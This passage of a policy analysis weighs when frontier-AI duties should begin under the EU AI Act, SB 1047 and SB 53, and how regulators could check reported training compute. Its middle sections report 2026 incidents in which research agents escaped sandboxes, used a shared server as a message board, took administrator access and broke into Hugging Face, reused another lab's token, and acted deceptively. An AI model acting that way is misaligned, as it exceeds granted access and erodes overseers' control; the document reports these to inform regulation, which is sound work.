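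The Commission can already make that comparison. Annex XI of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document the compute and time used for training, along with known or estimated energy consumption. Providers must give this documentation to the AI Office on request even if they are below T, which includes a company that claims to have stopped at 0.97T. California has no compute figures to compare, because SB 53 doesn't require developers to submit them.

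### Checking a reported figure

Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator check for under-reported compute by starting with two estimates, one based on the chips and one based on the model's size and data. If the estimates differ by more than a factor of ten, or conflict with other information the developer has disclosed, the regulator should suspect a false report and ask for the inputs. The AI Office could do this check with powers it already has.

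The check is too coarse for close cases, because honest estimates can differ by as much as a factor of two. A developer that used 1.2T and reported 0.95T would pass. The check also relies on the developer's own figures, so a developer that falsified both estimates consistently would pass too.

Energy use provides a third estimate. Suppose a developer reports using 40,000 chips for 80 days, and each chip, with its share of servers and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts. The data centre should have used about 108 gigawatt-hours. A meter reading of 134 gigawatt-hours would fit a run of 100 days. Meter readings help confirm the number of chips and the length of the run, but they are much less useful for checking utilisation, because a chip waiting for data still draws power.

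Cloud companies can supply evidence that doesn't come from the developer. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that they could act as intermediaries for regulators, much as banks do to combat money laundering. Cloud companies already keep billing records and basic technical data about how customers use their hardware. From these they could probably recognise a large training run and measure how much compute it used, without seeing the model. They could not tell what data a customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data.

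Erben and colleagues add that renting tens of thousands of connected chips to one customer for a long period would be evidence of a large run. But the rental record gives only an upper limit on the run's size. In the earlier example, 40,000 chips running for 100 days would perform 3.5 × 10^26 operations at full speed but about 0.7 × 10^26 at 20% utilisation, so a regulator could not tell from the record whether the model crossed the American threshold. More detailed data, such as the traffic between chips, would narrow the range.

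Cloud records are least useful for the largest models, because several leading developers own their data centres or have close partnerships with the companies that do. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to computing power that a company supplies to itself, but the company would then be vouching for its own figures. A developer could also split a training run among several cloud companies, none of which would see all of it. Hiding a run from physical monitoring seems to slow it down. In small fine-tuning tests in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), the slowdown was 28% to 69%.

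The EU also has a jurisdiction problem. Erben and colleagues estimate that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and they find it unclear whether the AI Act lets the Commission demand records from cloud companies at all. They suggest that developers could voluntarily ask their cloud companies for the data and submit it as proof of compliance. This would help honest developers in close cases, and the regulator might also learn something from a refusal to provide the data.

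### Finding runs that nobody declared

Regulators face a harder task when a company reports nothing. They could require cloud companies to identify their largest customers. Executive Order 14110 planned this for foreign customers, and Heim and colleagues wanted the US to extend it to domestic ones.

Another option is to keep a register of large computing clusters and their owners. Erben and colleagues point out that companies often publicise their clusters, as Meta did when it announced it was acquiring 350,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Regulators could also ask chip sellers to report large orders. As a last resort, they could use satellite images or electricity data to look for undisclosed clusters.

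A register identifies who could train a large model, but it would tell regulators little new about the biggest companies. At 30% utilisation, a cluster of 350,000 H100s would perform 10^25 operations in a little over a day and 10^26 in about 11 days, so knowing that the cluster exists tells regulators almost nothing about whether a particular model passed T. The register would be more useful for spotting a company that regulators had not been watching.

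Regulators can also compare a finished model's performance with its reported compute. If a model performs much better than others with the same reported compute, Erben and colleagues would investigate further. This requires no confidential information, so a regulator could use it for spot checks. But a company with an unusually efficient method would look the same as one that had under-reported its compute, and the check will produce more false alarms if the link between compute and capability weakens.

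Employees may be the best source on plans, because they know what the company expected. The EU AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. Erben and colleagues leave open whether that is enough for this purpose. California's protection under SB 53 may be too narrow for compute disputes, since it covers employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who schedules training runs could know that a forecast was false and still not be covered.

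Companies that build products on a general-purpose model can also alert the Commission by filing complaints against the model's provider, and a scientific panel that advises the Commission can send it a formal alert about a model. These complaints and alerts would usually come after release. Earlier detection would need something like the chips proposed by Shavit (2023), cited by Erben and colleagues, which would record their own activity for inspectors. The technology is not ready, and it would need the cooperation of chipmakers, cloud companies and governments around the world.

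### How much error should a law forgive?

Developers will notify regulators too often if they expect to be punished for every wrong estimate, and they have little reason to estimate carefully if they expect no consequences. Lawmakers have balanced these risks in different ways.

The European Commission's standard is the most detailed. Its 30% margin covers only an estimate that reflects the provider's best judgement. It is normally hard to disprove what a provider believed, but the duty to document assumptions makes this easier. In the first example, the developer would have to record why it assumed 24% utilisation, and the test results showing 30% would contradict that assumption. If the developer left the tests out of its file, an employee or a demand for internal documents could still reveal them.

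SB 1047 used a more objective test for cost, the amount "reasonably assessed by the developer". The Attorney General would have had to show only that a reasonable developer would not have reached the company's figure, regardless of what the company believed. But the bill didn't require the developer to keep a record of its cost calculation.

SB 53 sets no accuracy standard for compute. Its ban on misleading statements concerns catastrophic risk and compliance with the company's framework, and it exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. If a company honestly expects to end at 0.95 × 10^26 operations but ends at 1.02 × 10^26, it becomes a frontier developer when it passes the threshold, or when it decides to train past it, if that is sooner. Its honest forecast would help it show that it had not intended to exceed the threshold any earlier.

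A regulator could also remove the advantage of a low estimate by requiring developers to notify it at a lower figure. With a 30% margin, a run reported at 0.77T could actually use T, so a duty to notify from 0.77T would cover every run above T whose estimate was within the margin. But the regulator would receive more notices about models that never reach T, and some developers would aim for 0.76T.

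Penalties differ even more than accuracy standards. In the EU, a provider that gives a low figure is still subject to the Article 55 duties from the moment the model passed T, because the Commission backdates them. The Commission can also test the model and have the provider withdraw it from the market. It may set a lower fine for a provider that has kept its commitments under the Code of Practice. It can reverse an exemption that it granted on the basis of substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information.

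For the largest companies, the maximum fine under California's SB 53, $1 million per violation, is much smaller than the EU's. A company that weighed only the fines would take far more care over its European estimate. SB 1047 would have allowed higher fines than SB 53, but only after harm or an imminent risk to public safety, so a false estimate that led to neither could have brought at most a court order.

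No regulator appears to have publicly challenged a developer's compute figure, which is unsurprising because few figures are public. Calculations are unlikely to settle a dispute over a model near T, since two sound methods can give answers 40% apart. The company's records of what it assumed, and when, would probably matter more.

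## Does the timing of the duties match the timing of the risks?

A duty that is easy to enforce can still start too late to prevent harm. Before a model is released, someone can steal its weights, the model can do damage during training or testing, and people inside the company can misuse it. The table shows when each harm becomes possible and what the main laws require, or would have required, around that time.

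| Harm | When it becomes possible | EU AI Act | SB 1047 | SB 53, for large developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | From the start of pre-training, though early weights are worth little | Cybersecurity once compute passes 10^25 FLOP, on the Commission's reading | Cybersecurity before initial training | From the first day, a framework that explains how the company protects unreleased weights |
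| Accident in training or testing | Once the model can act through software tools, usually in reinforcement learning or evaluation | Unclear unless the model escapes and affects the EU market | Ability to shut the model down, before initial training | Whatever the company's framework promises |
| Misuse inside the company | Once staff can use a capable version | Nothing, unless the internal use counts as placing on the market | Assessment and safeguards before ordinary internal use | Framework, and regular summaries of any risk assessments |

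### Stolen weights

A thief who copies a model's weights after 2% of its pre-training run gets something nearly useless. The weights become more valuable as the run continues, and again with post-training. But good security takes time to build, so a developer has to start well before the weights are very valuable.

Anthropic's plans for its next model give an idea of how long. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that the company postponed training by at least six weeks to improve its security. Anthropic said no incident had caused the delay and that it would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic had planned to start pre-training in November. The company wanted to protect the weights better and improve the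 model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend.

Suppose a company instead started the same six weeks of security work when the EU duty began. A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP at a constant rate passes the EU threshold on day 9, so the work would finish on day 51, when more than half of the training was done. SB 1047 fits this risk better because its deadline comes before initial training.

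The incidents that AI companies reported in 2026 don't seem to include a theft of weights by an outsider, so the case for early security is based more on predicted risks than on past thefts. One incident came close, though. In July, OpenAI's own agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters and reached its stored cloud credentials. OpenAI later moved the weights of the model mainly responsible into restricted storage.

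### What went wrong in 2026, and at which stage

That access and the attack on Hugging Face were part of the same series of events. The damage happened during evaluations, but the behaviour that caused it had developed in post-training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behaviour to reinforcement learning runs that the company began in May and June for several research models it did not intend to release. In these runs, the models carried out tasks as agents on isolated virtual computers called sandboxes.

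OpenAI gives the dates in its technical report on the incident. On 8 May an agent that needed files from the internet, which OpenAI had blocked, tried and failed to get online through an internal server that supplied software packages. On 12 May another agent left a note on the server asking for a missing file, and others began using the server as a message board. By 26 May agents had reached the internet through a flaw in the server, and around that time an internal team noticed some of this activity.

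On 26 June, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation took administrator control of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI took the server offline after it failed on 4 July, and resumed testing on 7 July. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for solutions to their test tasks. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI connected it to its agents.

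The break-in came about nine weeks after the first escape attempt. A notice sent at the planning stage would have come too early to mention either event. SB 53's summaries of internal-use assessments are normally three months apart, so they could easily have missed the escape attempt too. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signals. The information that could have helped existed inside OpenAI from late May and concerned one set of training runs.

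Other incidents that year also happened late in development. The breaches Anthropic disclosed occurred during evaluations. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways that pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and restored limited access.

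OpenAI reported that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found two unsanctioned actions by GPT-5.6 Sol in one of the Institute's evaluations. In one case, the model reused an access token that another laboratory's agent had left in public view. The Institute said a possible cause was that it had not told the agents exactly how they could use the internet.

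InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that on 20 September an OpenAI agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. This was almost certainly reinforcement learning, because in pre-training a model only predicts text and doesn't carry out tasks.

| Incident | Stage | What would have had to be in place beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents set up a message board and reached the internet, May–June | Reinforcement learning | Tested containment, and monitoring from the start of the run |
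| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, July | Evaluation | Monitoring of tests, and someone with the authority and information to stop them |
| Anthropic's models breached outside systems | Evaluation | Containment that someone had checked before the tests |
| OpenAI's long-running model failed in new ways, reported in July | Internal use | Limited access and monitoring when staff began using it |
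| GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its task in a UK government test | Outside evaluation | Clear limits on internet use |
| An OpenAI agent queried a public chatbot, 20 September | Reinforcement learning, very probably | Tested containment |

None of these happened in planning or pre-training. The record is incomplete because it includes only what companies and testers noticed and chose to publish, and OpenAI published far more detail than most. But the pattern also has a simple explanation, which is that a model needs tools to attack anything, and developers usually give it tools in post-training.

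The record includes no case of an employee setting out to misuse an unreleased model, but the opportunity exists because staff can often use versions without the protections that customers get. When OpenAI reran the July evaluation with the instructions and surrounding software it uses in ChatGPT, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell by as much as a hundredfold, so an insider with the research version would have had a more dangerous model.

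Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is also concerned about internal use that is not misuse. In an essay published on 30 November, he proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve its successors. According to InfoCom, Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait, counted from the end of training. A duty that starts at release would not cover this use, because the company can do all of it before releasing the model.

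### Safety cases before reinforcement learning

OpenAI has itself argued for a duty at this stage. On 28 September, eight days after the chatbot incident, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run".

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The idea comes from safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already applied it to both deployment and development, including training and fine-tuning.

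OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning (The Indian Express, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*). Under them, developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating, keep tamper-proof records of what agents do, and monitor runs live so that an alert can pause them. They should also attack their own sandboxes using saved versions of the model from the same run. Developers can't do that last test before training, which may be why OpenAI wrote "continuing" and not "starting". On that reading, developers would keep adding to the documentation as the model improves, which is closer to a recurring duty than to SB 1047's protocol.

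A safety case written in April probably would not have prevented the July attack. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox, and the agents got out by combining flaws that nobody knew about, so the document would presumably have described the sandbox as secure. OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring system and thinks the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Although this is the company's own estimate, made after the attack, it suggests that the promise to watch a run and stop it would have been more useful than the argument that the run was safe.

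OpenAI also concedes that it will be hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that developers have not seen before.

Anthropic's chief executive would start the duties earlier. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), the principles for legislation in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) include mandatory risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally. He also wants the law to allow training to be blocked when a model's capabilities pass certain limits and its safeguards have not kept up. To use that power on a new model, a regulator would have to test a partly trained version or extrapolate from the previous model.

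### The case for waiting

The main argument for later duties is that nobody can test a model before it exists, which was also the core of the catch-22 complaint about SB 1047. OpenAI's decision in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is a good example. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI still hoped to use the same pre-trained base model for further reinforcement learning and future releases.

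Any document filed before pre-training would have described that base model equally well whether the later training went right or wrong. OpenAI's technical report on the July attack makes a similar point about one of the models involved. That model came from the same family as Astra but had different post-training, which the report describes as "where much of a model's behavior is shaped".

Documents written before training are likely to be general. A developer can describe its security precisely at that stage, because security concerns buildings, networks and staff. It can also describe its testing procedure, but it can only guess which dangers the tests will find. If the law demands a full risk assessment before training, the regulator may receive many pages that it can't check and the developer will have to rewrite.

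This argument's weak point is that the tests themselves can be dangerous. OpenAI ran the July evaluation to find out what its models could do and what safeguards they would need, and it reduced the existing safeguards so that the results would show the models' full abilities. A law whose duties begin only after the test results are in can't make those tests safer.

Developers also can't leave some decisions until after pre-training. OpenAI now includes more material on safe behaviour in its pre-training data and filters out synthetic data that might encourage bad behaviour. It is uncertain how much this helps, but a developer that skipped it can't add it later without training again. If lawmakers want to influence these choices, the duty has to apply before the training run starts.

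### How well does compute measure risk?

Any early duty needs a way to identify the models it covers, and before training there is little to go on except compute. The best-known critic of this approach, the computer scientist Sara Hooker, argued in 2024 that compute thresholds were short-sighted. In Ansari's summary, she held that the relationship between training compute and risk is neither stable nor steadily rising, and that thresholds ignore what developers can add when a model is in use. Heim and Koessler also cite her warning that thresholds may quickly become obsolete.

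Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker raised some relevant problems but misjudged the thresholds' purpose and described existing laws inaccurately. They agree that some high-compute models may be nearly harmless and some low-compute ones dangerous. They also agree that other measures track risk better, including "effective compute", which adjusts for improvements in training methods. But they defend training compute only as a first filter, and for that purpose they prioritize ease of measurement.

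Later critics have added detail to Hooker's argument. Ansari cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on how a developer could get advanced abilities while staying below a threshold by fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, expanding a model it already has, or using more compute when the model is in use. Ansari adds that much of an agent's ability comes from the tools and memory around the model, which a count of training compute leaves out.

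The July attack supports the critics on one point. The research model that did most of the damage was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part, so a compute count would probably not have distinguished them. They differed in their training, which for the research model had emphasised persistence and working with other agents. The hundredfold drop came from changing only the instructions and software around a model, with its training compute unchanged. If these models were over a threshold, it would have identified OpenAI as a company worth watching, which is roughly all Heim and Koessler ask of a threshold.

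Alternatives to compute thresholds have their own problems. In late 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits based on capability, measured partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that laboratories can hardly compare their scores and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't check the scores OpenAI has published. For compute, a regulator can at least get a rough figure from a cloud company's records.

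This disagreement matters more for heavy duties than for light ones, because filing an unneeded notice takes little effort. But no duty tied to compute applies to a dangerous model below the threshold, regardless of when the duty falls due.

### Light duties early, fuller duties later

Laws could avoid choosing between early and late duties by requiring at each stage only what the developer can know by then. The EU already does a simple version of this, with a notice before training and the Article 55 duties afterwards. Erben and colleagues' tiered notice is another version, though it mostly concerns information for the regulator. A fuller sequence, matched to the risks above, might look like this.

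| Point | What the developer can show | Duty this could support |
|---|---|---|
| Committing chips to a run | Planned compute and dates | Short notice to the regulator |
| Before pre-training | How it protects weights | Security measures |
| Before the model uses tools in training | Tests of the sandbox, monitoring plan, who can stop a run | Safety documentation, updated as the run continues |
| Before wider internal use | Test results, records of behaviour in training | Risk assessment and limits on access |
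| Release | Final compute and full test results | Public report |

Companies already take a similar approach in their own policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares company policies and finds that they typically schedule tests during training, before deployment and after deployment, and set conditions for halting development. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for smaller developers, starts with cheap preliminary tests and has a separate, fuller set of measures for frontier models.

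After the July attack, OpenAI went further. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each new stage. OpenAI relies mostly on sandboxes and monitoring during research, when the model's behaviour is least certain, and more on alignment as access widens. It also required Astra to pass alignment tests before broader internal use.

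Staging has drawbacks. Companies could dispute each boundary, much as they could dispute when training began. Reinforcement learning is also less of a single event than pre-training. OpenAI started runs for several research models within two months, and if each needed a separate safety document, staff could soon be copying it from the previous run. The measures themselves also take compute and time. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the compute of the work it covers, and that in August many Astra workloads were still waiting for upgraded environments.

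Heim and Koessler suggest that a law could impose precautions based on compute and let the developer drop them later if tests show they are unnecessary. This would reduce the cost of being too careful early on, but mainly for continuing expenses such as monitoring, because a company can't get back money it has already spent on a security system. SB 1047 and SB 53 had no such provision, while the EU lets a provider contest the classification itself.

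### Regulating the company instead of the model

Lawmakers could also attach duties to the developer, as Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. If a law covers a company based on characteristics such as its spending on AI research, nobody has to forecast the compute of a particular run. The duties would apply before, during and after every run, including those that stop early.

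The July attack supports this approach because much of what failed was company-wide rather than specific to one model. Agents from separate runs connected through a shared server, using shared credentials. An internal team saw warning signs in May, but their significance was not clear to the leaders handling the outage in July. OpenAI's remedies were mostly company-wide too, such as isolating its research clusters and deciding who can stop a run. Accurate filings on each model could still have left out the shared server.

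SB 53 is already partly a company-based law, since its framework duty covers a large developer's models together. But a company that writes its own framework can also choose its scope. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its duties under SB 53 and the EU Act, applies its risk processes to models deployed externally and, in some cases, to models deployed internally where the risk is that a model gets around oversight. A research model that the company never deploys seems not to be covered. A company-based law would have to specify that it covers unreleased models.

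A rule based on company spending would also need a threshold, and it too could take effect too late. Suppose a law covers companies that spent more than $1 billion on AI research in the previous calendar year. A company that spends $200 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would be covered only from January 2028, perhaps after training its first very large model. SB 53's revenue test has the same lag. The law could use planned spending instead, but then regulators would again have to judge a forecast, and a yearly budget is harder to check than a budget for one training run.

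Company duties also can't replace tests of particular models. OpenAI produced GPT-6.1 Astra and its predecessor a few weeks apart, under much the same rules, but judged only one of them fit to release.
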